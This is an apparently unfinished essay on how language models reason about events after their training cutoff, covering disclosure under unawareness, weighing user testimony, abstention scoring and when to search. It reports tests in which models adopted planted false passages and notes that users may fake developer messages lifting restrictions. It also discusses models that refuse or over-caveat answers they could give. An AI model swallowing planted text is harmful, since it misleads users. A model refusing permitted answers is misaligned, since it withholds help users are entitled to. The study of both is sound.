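When both sides are aware of everything relevant, staying silent often fails to hide information. Suppose a seller's goods have a quality of 1, 2 or 3, which the seller can prove, and the buyer thinks all three are equally likely. If the seller proves nothing, the buyer at first expects the average, 2, so a seller with quality 3 would rather prove it. The buyer can work this out, and will then take silence to mean 1 or 2, which average 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would now rather prove it too. Only a seller with quality 1 has no reason to prove it, so the buyer can infer from silence that the quality is 1.

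Economists call this process unravelling. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that unravelling also requires a cautious buyer, who gives some probability to every quality that a reasonable seller might be hiding. A buyer who assumed the best would give the seller no reason to prove anything.

The argument fails if the buyer is unaware that there is something to disclose. Heifetz and colleagues show this with goods that vary in two ways, only one of which the buyer is aware of. The following example is invented but has the same structure. A cable company wants to charter a repair ship, which may be old or new. Some ships are registered under the Halden accord, which requires them to answer calls from six governments. Registration makes a new ship more useful, but an old ship breaks down more often under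 the extra work. The company assumes that every ship is unregistered unless it hears of the accord.

| Ship | Charter if the company knows everything | Charter if it hears only the ship's age |
|---|---|---|
| Old, registered | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Old, unregistered | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| New, unregistered | 30 weeks | 30 weeks |
| New, registered | 40 weeks | 30 weeks |

The owner of a new registered ship will mention the accord, because doing so adds ten weeks to the charter. The owner of an old registered ship gains ten weeks by proving the ship's age and saying nothing else. A company that knows about the accord would suspect that the old ship is registered, because the owner of an unregistered one would have shown that it was unregistered. A company unaware of the accord can't infer this, and a model advising it from what was known in June would approve the 20 weeks.

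*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches the same result for a buyer who is unaware that a product has a rating. If the seller discloses the rating, the buyer becomes aware of it and updates on it. If the seller says nothing, the buyer's beliefs stay the same, so every seller with a rating worse than average prefers silence. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) finds a similar motive in contracts, where an informed party may do best to disclose only what fits the possibilities the other side already considers. According to Heifetz and colleagues, a laboratory experiment by Li and Schipper gave some support to the prediction that unawareness can stop unravelling.

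Competition between sellers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Schipper describes a study by Li, Peitz and Zhao of two rival firms whose products may have a harmful side effect that consumers have never considered. Either firm could tell consumers about both products, but both may keep quiet if the news would shrink the whole market. A model that compares two companies' brochures could therefore miss a new risk that neither company mentions.

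Most users aren't selling anything, and their silence usually has an innocent explanation. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) mentions two reasons unravelling can fail even without unawareness: disclosure may be costly, and the receiver may not know what the sender is able to disclose. A user who asks for a letter to the finance minister may not have heard that Orla Venn resigned, or may think it too obvious to mention. The model shouldn't take the user's silence as evidence that Venn is still in office.

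A model that hasn't heard of the accord but knows it may be missing something can ask a general question, such as "Have any rules on repair ships changed since June?" The shipowner then has to tell the truth, lie or avoid the question, and avoiding it is a bad sign.

Users can be unaware too. Someone who has never heard of training cutoffs won't notice that an answer lacks a date. If a model names Venn as finance minister without adding that its information is from June, this user has no reason to doubt the answer, so the model can't rely on users to ask how old its information is.

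### How far to believe a user

The two steps in *Dynamic Awareness* suit a seller who can prove what the rating is. A user's remark makes the model aware of a possible event but usually doesn't prove that it happened, so the model still has to decide how likely it is.

Suppose the model accepts that an event could have happened after its training cutoff, and gives it a probability of 5 per cent before considering what the user says. Suppose also that users are 50 times as likely to mention such an event if it is real as if it is not. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 50, according to Bayes' rule, gives 50 to 19, or a probability of about 72 per cent. The table shows the results for other kinds of testimony.

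| How many times likelier the statement is if the event is real | Probability after the statement |
|---|---|
| 1 (the user would say it either way) | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 500 | 96% |

A model rarely knows whether a particular user is honest, and a few deceptive users can make a user's statement much weaker evidence. Suppose the model gives an event a 5 per cent probability before a user mentions it. Honest users mention the event in 1 in 100 conversations if it is real and 1 in 5,000 if it is not, perhaps because they have misremembered something. Deceptive users mention it in 1 in 100 conversations either way. If a tenth of users are deceptive, a mention is about 8.5 times as likely if the event is real as if it is not, and it raises the probability to 31 per cent. If one user in a hundred is deceptive, the probability rises to 64 per cent.

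The model should judge a claim by how many people would make it if it were false. Hardly anyone gains by inventing an agreement about cable-repair ships. Many people might invent a message from the developer that lifts a restriction, so the model should give that claim much less weight, even if most of its users are honest.

An unusual detail isn't in itself a reason for doubt. Suppose a newspaper reports the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, and it prints the right number 99 per cent of the time. That number had a one in a million chance of being drawn, but the reader should still be 99 per cent confident in it, because a misprint was very unlikely to produce that particular number. Similarly, an agreement is unlikely to be called the "Halden accord", but a user who made up an agreement would also be unlikely to choose that name.

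### Models that accept a false report

The models that denied real events gave users' reports too little weight, but an experiment from November 2026 found the opposite error. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models questions about dated events and gave them short passages that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written in the style of news reports. For each question, one passage supported the right answer, one supported a planted false answer, and one didn't contain the answer. The basic prompt said that the passage could be incorrect and that the models should give the answer they believed. The models could also decline to answer.

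The test had 1,827 questions about events from before the models' cutoffs and 1,802 about later events, up to April 2026. Lai and Huang also tried prompting the models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but still to base the answer mainly on it. The table shows the results. All six models are fairly old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available to test on the earlier events.

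| Model | False answer adopted, before cutoff | False answer adopted, after cutoff | Right answer from true passage, after cutoff | False answer adopted with check, after cutoff | Right answer with check, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% | 94.0% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% | 89.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% | 91.2% | 78.0% |
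| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% | 76.9% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% | 94.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 71.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 56.0% |

On post-cutoff events, the models adopted the false answer planted in the passage in about 72 to 94 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 92 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for earlier events, where it often had knowledge from training to check the passage against. For those earlier events, it adopted the false answer 33 per cent of the time when it could answer correctly without a passage and 76 per cent of the time when it couldn't.

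These figures don't show that the models were simply gullible. Without a passage, they answered at most 10 per cent of the post-cutoff questions correctly, and the false passages were fluent and gave no sources to assess, so nothing in them revealed that they were false. If 2 per cent of the passages a model reads in ordinary use are false, believing all of them gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time. The models' responses also depended to some extent on what the passages contained. For example, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 60 per cent of the post-cutoff questions when the passage lacked the answer.

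The models adopted false answers about as often as true ones, and a bare answer doesn't warn the user that it might be false. The prompts allowed only a final answer, with no explanation. A model that could write "according to the passage you gave me" would have made the same inference without presenting it as established fact.

Asking for a check didn't help the models tell true passages from false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick adopted fewer false answers, but their correct answers fell by an even larger number. Of the 247 false answers that Claude stopped giving, 243 became refusals and four became correct. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1 adopted almost as many false answers as before, and o4-mini adopted more. All six models gave fewer correct answers when the passage was true.

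The instruction to treat the passage as the main source caused part of the trouble. On 902 of the later questions, Lai and Huang gave five models this instruction without asking for a check, and all five adopted more false answers than under the basic prompt. The rate rose most for o4-mini, from 82 to 97 per cent.

The instruction could even override facts that the model had good reason to trust. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, after o4-mini's cutoff, but the model gave the right date when given no passage. Under the checking prompt, it adopted a false 2028 date. Lai and Huang found 31 post-cutoff cases of this kind and asked o4-mini to state what it knew before answering. It still gave the false answer in 27, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

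Another prompt warned the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told them to trust their own knowledge over it. For events before the cutoff, this restored between 82 and 99 per cent of the correct answers that the checking prompt had replaced with false ones, and hardly affected accuracy on true passages. On the 902 questions about later events, o4-mini still adopted the false answer 75 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent.

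This prompt could be harmful when a model's knowledge is out of date, because under it the model treats a passage that contradicts its knowledge as probably wrong. A model whose training data lists Orla Venn as finance minister would then reject a true report of her resignation. A better instruction would have the model rely less on its memory when the fact could have changed since the cutoff.

### How earlier beliefs affect the use of evidence

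*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, June 2026) examined how models treat evidence that contradicts what they already believe. The researchers first asked seven models to judge claims without evidence. They repeated each question and counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then showed the models evidence and asked again.

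For post-cutoff events, the researchers used 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's record of current events in 2024 and 2025, and kept only those the models had judged wrongly. Since all the claims were true and the possible verdicts were "support" and "refute", every wrong verdict was "refute". The evidence came from the sources Wikipedia cited. In a separate test on other claims, they altered the evidence to make it false and checked whether models kept their correct verdicts.

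| Model | Accepted a true post-cutoff claim after reading true evidence | Kept a confident, correct verdict after reading false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 25% | 49% |

Llama 3 8B accepted nearly all the true news, but false evidence also misled it more than it misled any other model. Its high score on recent events therefore reflects a general tendency to accept what it reads. Gemini 2.5 Flash still denied about three quarters of the true claims after reading real evidence, which resembles Gemini 3's rejection of Karpathy's articles. Phi-4 did badly on both tests, rejecting most of the true news yet abandoning about half of its confident, correct verdicts.

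On the claims that didn't concern recent events, all seven models corrected a wrong verdict more often when they had been unsure of it. Given true evidence, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67 per cent of the mistakes it had been unsure of and 41 per cent of those it had been confident about. All but Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern on post-cutoff claims. Holding on to a confident verdict is reasonable if the confidence has a good basis. But a model can be confident about a post-cutoff event merely because it has no record of it, and that confidence then makes it less likely to accept evidence that would correct it.

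A model's accuracy without evidence did not reliably predict how well it used evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 88 per cent of the older claims correctly from memory, but only 45 per cent when given false evidence. DeepSeek-V3 fell to the same level from 64 per cent. Size seems to help, at least among the Llama 3 models, where the 70-billion-parameter version was much better than the smaller ones at accepting true evidence and rejecting false evidence.

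Differences between the tasks may explain why some models had low acceptance rates, while every model in FutureBench accepted most of what it read about recent events. Lai and Huang asked open questions, such as who held a post, and the passage supplied an answer where the model usually had none. Sun and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, and used only claims that the model had already denied. A model may therefore accept a new name when a user asks who holds a post, but reject the same name when a user asks whether the story is true. How far the model believes a report should depend on how likely the report would be to appear if it were false, and neither response takes this into account.

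## What a calibrated answer says

A model without a search tool can't find out the December interest rate, whether Orla Venn is still finance minister or what the Halden accord contains. It can still answer each question usefully if it distinguishes between what it remembers from training, what it could have learned in training and what is true.

### What a missing record lets a model say

| Statement | What it is about | When a model can make it | Example |
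|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no record of it" | The model's memory | It finds nothing under that name | The Halden accord, if the user gives no date |
| "I could not have a record of it" | The period the training data cover | The event, if real, came after the cutoff | An agreement that the user dates to September 2026 |
| "It did not happen" | The world | The event would have left a record before the cutoff, or general knowledge rules it out | The capture of Nicolás Maduro in 2019 |

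People often hear "I have no record of it" as a polite denial. A hotel clerk who says this about your booking usually means that you don't have a room. So when a model knows that an event would be too recent for its training data, it should tell the user, so that they don't take the missing record as evidence against the event. GPT-4o did the reverse in its reply about Biden and Xi, where it made a claim about everyone's records although the gap was in its own answer.

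The user who asks about the Halden accord gives no date, so the model can't be sure that the accord is too recent for it to know about. That is likely if the accord is real and well known.

### An answer to each question

The model should give the last known interest rate, its date, and the chance that it has changed. Suppose the rate was 3 per cent in June, and the bank leaves it unchanged at 80 per cent of its meetings and raises or lowers it by a quarter-point at 10 per cent each. After four meetings, the chance that the rate is 3 per cent is about 49 per cent, and the chance that it is between 2.75 and 3.25 per cent is about 92 per cent. A good answer would be "The rate was 3 per cent in June. There is about an even chance that it is different now, but it has probably moved by no more than a quarter-point."

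The answer about Venn is a dated presumption, a claim the model assumes is still true because such things seldom change in the time that has passed. At the turnover rate used earlier, she has about a 90 per cent chance of still being in office. "She was finance minister in June and probably still is" is accurate, although she has resigned. The model can say "probably" because ministers rarely leave, not because it has seen no report that she resigned, since it could not have seen one.

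If the user wants a letter to the finance minister instead, the model can leave the name out, or use Venn's name and ask the user to check it.

For the accord, the model has no earlier value to report. It can say that the name is unfamiliar and sounds like an agreement, possibly a recent one, but it should not guess who signed it. The user wanted an opinion, and if they describe the accord, the model can give one that is useful whether or not the accord exists: "If six governments have agreed to share repair ships, the main difficulty will be deciding whose cable to repair first."

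### When to answer at all

A simple scoring rule shows how confident a model should be before it commits to an answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this reasoning to explain why models make things up. Most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who train models to do well on them reward guessing. The paper recommends that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers.

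The table applies three penalties to statements from the example. The probabilities for the accord come from the earlier calculation, in which the missing record lowered the chance that the accord exists from 50 to 29 per cent.

| Statement | Probability | *k* = 1 (over 50%) | *k* = 3 (over 75%) | *k* = 19 (over 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 3 per cent | 49% | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
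| The rate is between 2.75 and 3.25 per cent | 92% | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| Venn is finance minister | 90% | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| Venn was finance minister in June | Over 99% | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| The Halden accord exists | 29% | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| The Halden accord does not exist | 71% | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |

A model can often meet the threshold by claiming less. It can give a range instead of a figure, or use the past tense with a date. The last row shows the danger of a low penalty, since the model following the rule would deny an accord that six governments have signed. Denial is a bad policy here only because telling someone that a real event did not happen does serious harm, and the person who sets *k* has to judge how serious that harm is.

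The rule also takes *p* as given. The 71 per cent depends on the model's starting figure of 50 per cent, which nothing in its training data specifically supports. If it had started from 80 per cent, the chance that the accord does not exist would be 38 per cent. If the model can only narrow the probability to between 38 and 71 per cent, the expected score for a denial when *k* is 1 is anywhere from −0.24 to +0.42 points, and the rule doesn't determine whether to give one. One could require even the lowest reasonable probability to pass the threshold. That is sensible when errors are serious, but it would keep the model from answering many questions where its best guess is good.

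The model has no list of possible contents for the accord to assign probabilities to. Any particular set of signatories it made up would almost certainly be wrong, so here the rule does recommend abstaining.

Overlooking a possibility causes the opposite problem. A model that leaves out the chance that Venn has resigned will be nearly certain that she is still minister, so its confidence will pass any threshold. Penalizing errors can't help until the model accounts for how often ministers leave.

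### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains that model's instructions as of 1 September. They give a cutoff of the end of June 2026, the same as in the example. Anthropic tells the model to answer as a highly informed person in June 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. The second half of that instruction is essential because it changes the answer. A well-informed person asked in June whether Venn is finance minister would say yes, but if they knew the question came from December, they would naturally say "she was when I last heard".

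Anthropic's other rules fit the forms of answer above quite well. When asked about current office-holders, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If it states a specific name or figure that it can't verify, it should say so, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. This separates a fact the model remembers but can't verify, such as Venn's name, from one it would have to invent, such as the accord's signatories.

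The warning "may be outdated" doesn't distinguish an interest rate with an even chance of having changed from a minister with a one in ten chance of having been replaced. Anthropic doesn't ask the model to indicate which is more likely to be out of date.

Anthropic tells Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff that it can't verify without search. Following this rule would have prevented ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. The model still has to judge whether an undated claim falls under the rule, and it should assume so for a supposedly famous agreement it has never heard of. It also has to judge how much to say about likelihood. A report that a minister has resigned is far more plausible than a report that a country has abolished all its taxes, and a model can say so without confirming or denying either. If it treats the rule as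 a ban on any opinion, it withholds useful information. The rule also doesn't require neutrality about claims that reasoning alone can settle. For example, the model can deny that someone discovered an even prime number greater than 2 in August.

A developer can supply the facts about a few events, as Anthropic did in the Claude Opus 5 prompt with a notice about the suspension of two Claude models in June. Anthropic states in the notice that the model doesn't deny the suspension. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such prompts, says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. Without it, a model that followed the general rule could not have confirmed a widely reported fact about its own developer.

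Such notices go out of date too. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to look for newer information on the suspension when it can search. Its list of the latest Claude models included Fable 5.1 on 30 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 describes that model as the newest in its family. That was true then, but it would mislead users if the text stayed in place after Fable 5.2 came out. A date beside each such statement would let the model treat it as possibly out of date, as it should treat its own memories.

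Willison notes that Anthropic publishes these prompts for its consumer chat apps but not for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking adds an option that the simple scoring rule leaves out. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −0.6 and −3 points. These values are invented, but they respect OpenAI's order. The best policy is then as follows:

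- Below 50 per cent confidence, give no answer.
- Between 50 and 86 per cent, give a hedged answer.
- Above 86 per cent, answer without a hedge.

With these values, a plain "yes" about Venn scores 0.6 points on average and a hedged one scores 0.48. If a confident error loses 9 points instead of 3, the plain answer averages zero and the hedged one is better. OpenAI similarly advises that a model express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when an error could cause serious harm.

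OpenAI lists outdated information as a separate cause of uncertainty and suggests the phrase "If my information is up to date". It also tells models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Everyday words are easier to read, but "probably" could mean 60 or 95 per cent. Adding the date of the information makes up for much of this vagueness, since a user who knows how often the bank changes its rate can judge how far to trust a figure from June.

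According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. False and unsupported premises need different replies, but ChatGPT treated the report of Maduro's capture as false when it merely had no support for it. OpenAI acknowledged in the October version of the document that its released models did not yet fully follow it, so a model may not follow this guidance in practice.

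### The costs of too much humility

A model that refuses every question about the present never denies a real event, but it also withholds many answers that would be correct. Suppose it knows who held 200 ministerial posts in June, and 180 of those ministers are still in office in December. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, naming all 200 earns 180 − 60 = 120 points and refusing earns none. Refusal can also misrepresent what the model knows. For example, GPT-5 picked the right value for 61 per cent of the financial facts it said it didn't know.

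In the Model Spec, OpenAI marks some replies as faulty for being too cautious. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The bad reply is that the reasons are hard to know and any answer is speculation, while the good reply gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. In another example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a fixed code that software computes from a text. This hash is widely available online, and OpenAI considers it a minor fault to give the right code but add "If I remember correctly". In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback.

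Caveats also lose their value when they appear everywhere. Suppose ten of a model's hundred answers are out of date and it adds "this may be outdated" to all hundred. The warning doesn't help the reader find the ten. Anthropic comes close to asking for this when it tells Fable 5.1 to give a warning wherever its knowledge could be superseded, since almost any fact about a living person or a working company could change. But it also tells the model to mention the cutoff only when relevant, which favors fewer warnings.

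A wrong stated cutoff can make a model underconfident even if it follows good rules. If the system prompt in the example gave June 2025 by mistake, the model would calculate that its information was 17 months old instead of five. It would put the chance that Venn had left at 30 per cent instead of 10, and it would neither confirm nor deny events from a year that its training data cover well.

The error can also come from the conversation. Users of Anthropic's apps can switch models partway through, so an earlier message may give another model's cutoff. Anthropic warns Fable 5.1 about this in its prompt, so that the model doesn't take such a message for a mistake about itself.

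### Training a model to admit ignorance

Instructions in a prompt work only if the model already has some tendency to admit ignorance, and later training can destroy that tendency. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on a small set of new facts. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis, who died long after the model's cutoff. The original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, versions of the model named Ringo Starr or a 14-year-old boy.

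SEAT makes two changes to ordinary fine-tuning. It freezes most of the model's weights, chosen at random, and updates only the rest. Freezing 80 per cent worked best. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalises the model if its response to the copy drifts from the original model's. If the new fact is that Ilse Marrin is finance minister, the copy might be about a nonexistent Ulla Morrin. The model learns the fact about Marrin but should still answer that it has no information about Morrin.

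Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on news from January to June 2025 and then asked them questions that nobody could answer. The table shows how often human judges found that a model properly admitted it didn't know.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with other data mixed in | 65% | 78% |
| SEAT | 98% | 100% |

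All three methods taught the models the new facts almost perfectly. The SEAT models also recalled 99 per cent of the ordinary facts in a separate check, so they had not simply learned to refuse. Both parts of the method contributed. In a test on Llama with invented facts, freezing weights alone gave 81 per cent, the altered names alone gave 63 per cent, and both together gave 95 per cent.

SEAT preserves the original model's behavior, including its faults, so a model that tended to deny recent events would presumably keep doing so. When asked about Farrell, the SEAT version answered that it was not aware of the announcement and had no access to current events, and asked who Farrell was. That is far better than inventing a death. But the question contained a date after the model's cutoff, so the best answer would have been that the model could not have a record of the announcement.

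In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to respect a cutoff that the user imposes. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter using only information from before May 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk later bought it. Models often fail at this. "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. These results are a reason to doubt that role-play alone, such as answering like a person in June 2026, will keep a model within its limits.

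Ding and colleagues' method, temporal critique, trains a smaller model to write critiques of candidate answers instead of training it on correct answers. It learns from critiques by a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which explain which facts nobody could have known by the given date and judge whether the answer is acceptable. When a user later asks the smaller model a question, it answers without writing a critique first. The table shows how often models revealed the outcome of an event that happened after the imposed date, averaged over dates 1, 14 and 30 days before the event.

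| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77% | 70% |
| Instruction to check its own answer | 30% | 15% |
| Training on correct answers | 36% | 21% |
| Temporal critique | 1% | 6% |

With only an instruction, GPT-5.4 revealed 22 per cent of outcomes. It revealed 50 per cent when the imposed date was one day before the event and 7 per cent when it was 30 days before. The second task was to write encyclopedia-style text as of a past date. With temporal critique, the share of the smaller Qwen model's claims that contained information from after that date fell only from 22 to 14 per cent, though its accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent.

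The first task counts any reply other than the true outcome as a success, including a refusal or a bad guess, so a low score doesn't show that a model reasons well about what it hasn't learned. More importantly, these models have learned the outcomes and are trained to withhold them, which is useful for testing an investment strategy on past data but is the opposite of admitting real ignorance. Used carelessly, such training could teach a model to claim not to know facts it has learned. It might still help with post-cutoff events by teaching a model to check when each fact became known. The model could then recognize that "Venn is finance minister" dates from June at the latest and put the sentence in the past tense.

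## When to search

A model with a search tool can often look up who is finance minister today instead of answering "she was finance minister in June." But every search takes time and money, and it can bring pages with false information into the context window. The model has to judge whether a search is worthwhile before it knows what the search will find.

### What a search is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an inquiry instead of before it, minus any loss from the inquiry itself. Suppose a search always finds the truth but loses the user 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 50 and "I don't know" loses 10.

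By 5 December, there is about a 10 per cent chance that Orla Venn has left office, so naming her from memory has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50, or 5. A search removes that loss, and subtracting 1 for the search itself leaves a value of information of 4. One week after the cutoff, the chance that she had left was only about 0.5 per cent, so a search would have gained 0.25, less than the 1 subtracted for searching.

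| What the user wants to know | Best reply without a search | Expected cost of that reply | Value of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact interest rate in December | "I don't know" | 10 | 9 |
| The finance minister in December | "Venn" | 5 | 4 |
| The finance minister a week after the cutoff | "Venn" | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| What the Halden accord requires | "I don't know" | 10 | 9 |

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as having to search, a search is worthwhile when the best reply from memory is a name or a figure with more than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If finance ministers change once every four years on average, the chance of a new one passes 2 per cent about a month after the cutoff. An answer that states its date warns the user that it may be old, so an error does less harm and a search is less valuable.

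Real searches sometimes lead to wrong answers. If the chance of error is *p* from memory and *e* after a search, the gain is 50 × (*p* − *e*). With *e* at 3 per cent, a search about Venn still gains 3.5. But if the model has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong from memory, searching makes an error more likely.

A search that finds nothing can also be useful. The accord's absence from the training data was only weak evidence against it, but by December news sites would almost certainly have reported on a real one. If a thorough search has a 2 per cent chance of missing a real accord, an empty result lowers the probability that the accord exists from 50 to about 2 per cent. An empty result is much weaker evidence against something that supposedly happened an hour ago.

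### Why an unaware model doesn't look

The calculation for Venn works only if the model gives some probability to her having left office. Suppose a user asks for a letter to the finance minister, and the model considers only states in which Venn holds the office. In all of them, a search would confirm her name and leave the letter unchanged, so the expected gain is zero and the value of searching is −1. Higher stakes don't change this because they multiply a gain of zero, so the model can calculate correctly from the states it considers and still never search.

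A catch-all for people the model can't name solves this problem, even if the model never thinks of Ilse Marrin. The earlier estimate included a 3 per cent chance that such a person now holds the office. That chance alone makes the expected gain from searching 0.03 × 50, or 1.5, which is enough to justify the search.

For the same reason, a model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should search. If a developer told a model to search whenever it was less than 95 per cent confident, it would look up the interest rate but not the name in the letter. The model will be as confident about Venn in December as it was in June unless something in the context window makes it allow for the time that has passed.

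Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence is a better guide to its accuracy on older facts. Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about facts from before May 2024 in *Look It Up*, whose current version reports tests from August 2026. Without a search tool, the models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points on average. With the tool, the gap rose to between 17 and 27 points because the models became overconfident. Even the smaller gap was measured on questions tied to past dates, whose answers could not have changed since training.

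### Other reasons to search

A model can instead estimate the chance that a fact has changed from the time since its cutoff and how often that kind of fact changes. The table shows when that chance passes 2 per cent for invented but plausible rates of change.

| Kind of fact | Average number of changes a year | Time until a search is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 0.001 | 20 years |
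| The main provisions of a law | 0.05 | 5 months |
| A finance minister | 0.25 | 1 month |
| A company's newest phone | 1 | 1 week |
| A shop price | 12 | 15 hours |

Putting a fact in the right row can be difficult. Astronomers keep finding more moons of Saturn, for example, even though the number of known moons looks like a fixed fact. An average rate can also be badly wrong in a particular case, such as that of a minister whose government faced an election in September.

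An unfamiliar name is a good reason to search, because it may refer to something new. *FutureMind* (2026), a paper on small language models, includes a search prompt that lists unfamiliar terms as a trigger. Some of these names will turn out to be misspelled or obscure rather than new, but the model usually couldn't have given much of an answer about those without searching.

This trigger fails when a familiar name gains a new meaning. Suppose banks began selling a new kind of loan in September and called it a "tern". A user asks, "What is the average life of a tern?" The model recognises the name as a seabird's and gives a lifespan. The question fits both meanings, because bankers also speak of the average life of a loan. If the conversation had been about paying for a ship, the mismatch between that topic and seabirds would be a reason to search. Without such context, the model can only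 make its interpretation obvious, as in "Terns, the seabirds, live for...", so that the user can correct it. A new meaning close to the old one is more dangerous. If governments had amended an agreement and kept its name, neither the model nor the user might notice that they were referring to different versions.

A surprising claim from the user should also prompt a search unless reasoning alone can settle it, since the model could be wrong whether it accepts or rejects the claim. Software can easily do the opposite. After Perplexity wrongly denied Nicolás Maduro's capture, a company spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore spent less computing power on the question and may have relied on stale data. Cutting back on the search prevents the model from confirming a real event, even though some implausible questions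 may come from fraudsters.

The higher the stakes, the less likely an error has to be before a search is worthwhile. If the harm from naming the wrong minister is only 5, as in a casual quiz, a search becomes worthwhile after about 11 months. If the name goes into a contract and the harm is 5,000, it becomes worthwhile after about seven hours. Emergencies are harder to judge. Someone asking how to help a choking child badly needs a correct answer, but first-aid advice changes slowly and even a short delay could be disastrous. High stakes can therefore increase the harm from the delay as well as the value of searching.

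The letter to the finance minister is still the hardest case. The request contains no unfamiliar name or surprising claim, and it doesn't look like a question about current affairs. The fact that could have changed, Venn's name, appears only in the model's reply. Before replying, a model could therefore check its draft for details such as prices and the names of office-holders, and look up any that are likely to have changed.

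### Searching for something unknown

A model that doesn't know the Halden accord's name can find the accord only through a broad search. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies a similar problem, in which an agent knows there may be useful actions it is unaware of.

Halpern and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and may lead to another state. In their version, the agent starts with only some of the actions, plus a special one called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. Someone playing a video game for the first time explores by pressing buttons to see what happens.

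D(*j*, *t*) is the probability that the *t*-th attempt to explore a state reveals a new action, if *j* actions are left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. It can rise, as when someone looking for the power button on a phone has fewer places left to check, or fall, as when a mathematician who has spent years looking for a proof begins to doubt that there is one.

In one of their examples, exactly one action is missing. The agent knows that it exists and how much reward it brings, but not what it is. D(1, *t*) is 1/(*t* + 1)², so the chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance that the first *t* attempts all fail is

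(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × ... × (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)²) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

This is always more than one half. However long the agent explores, it will probably never find the action.

In general, the outcome depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on without end:

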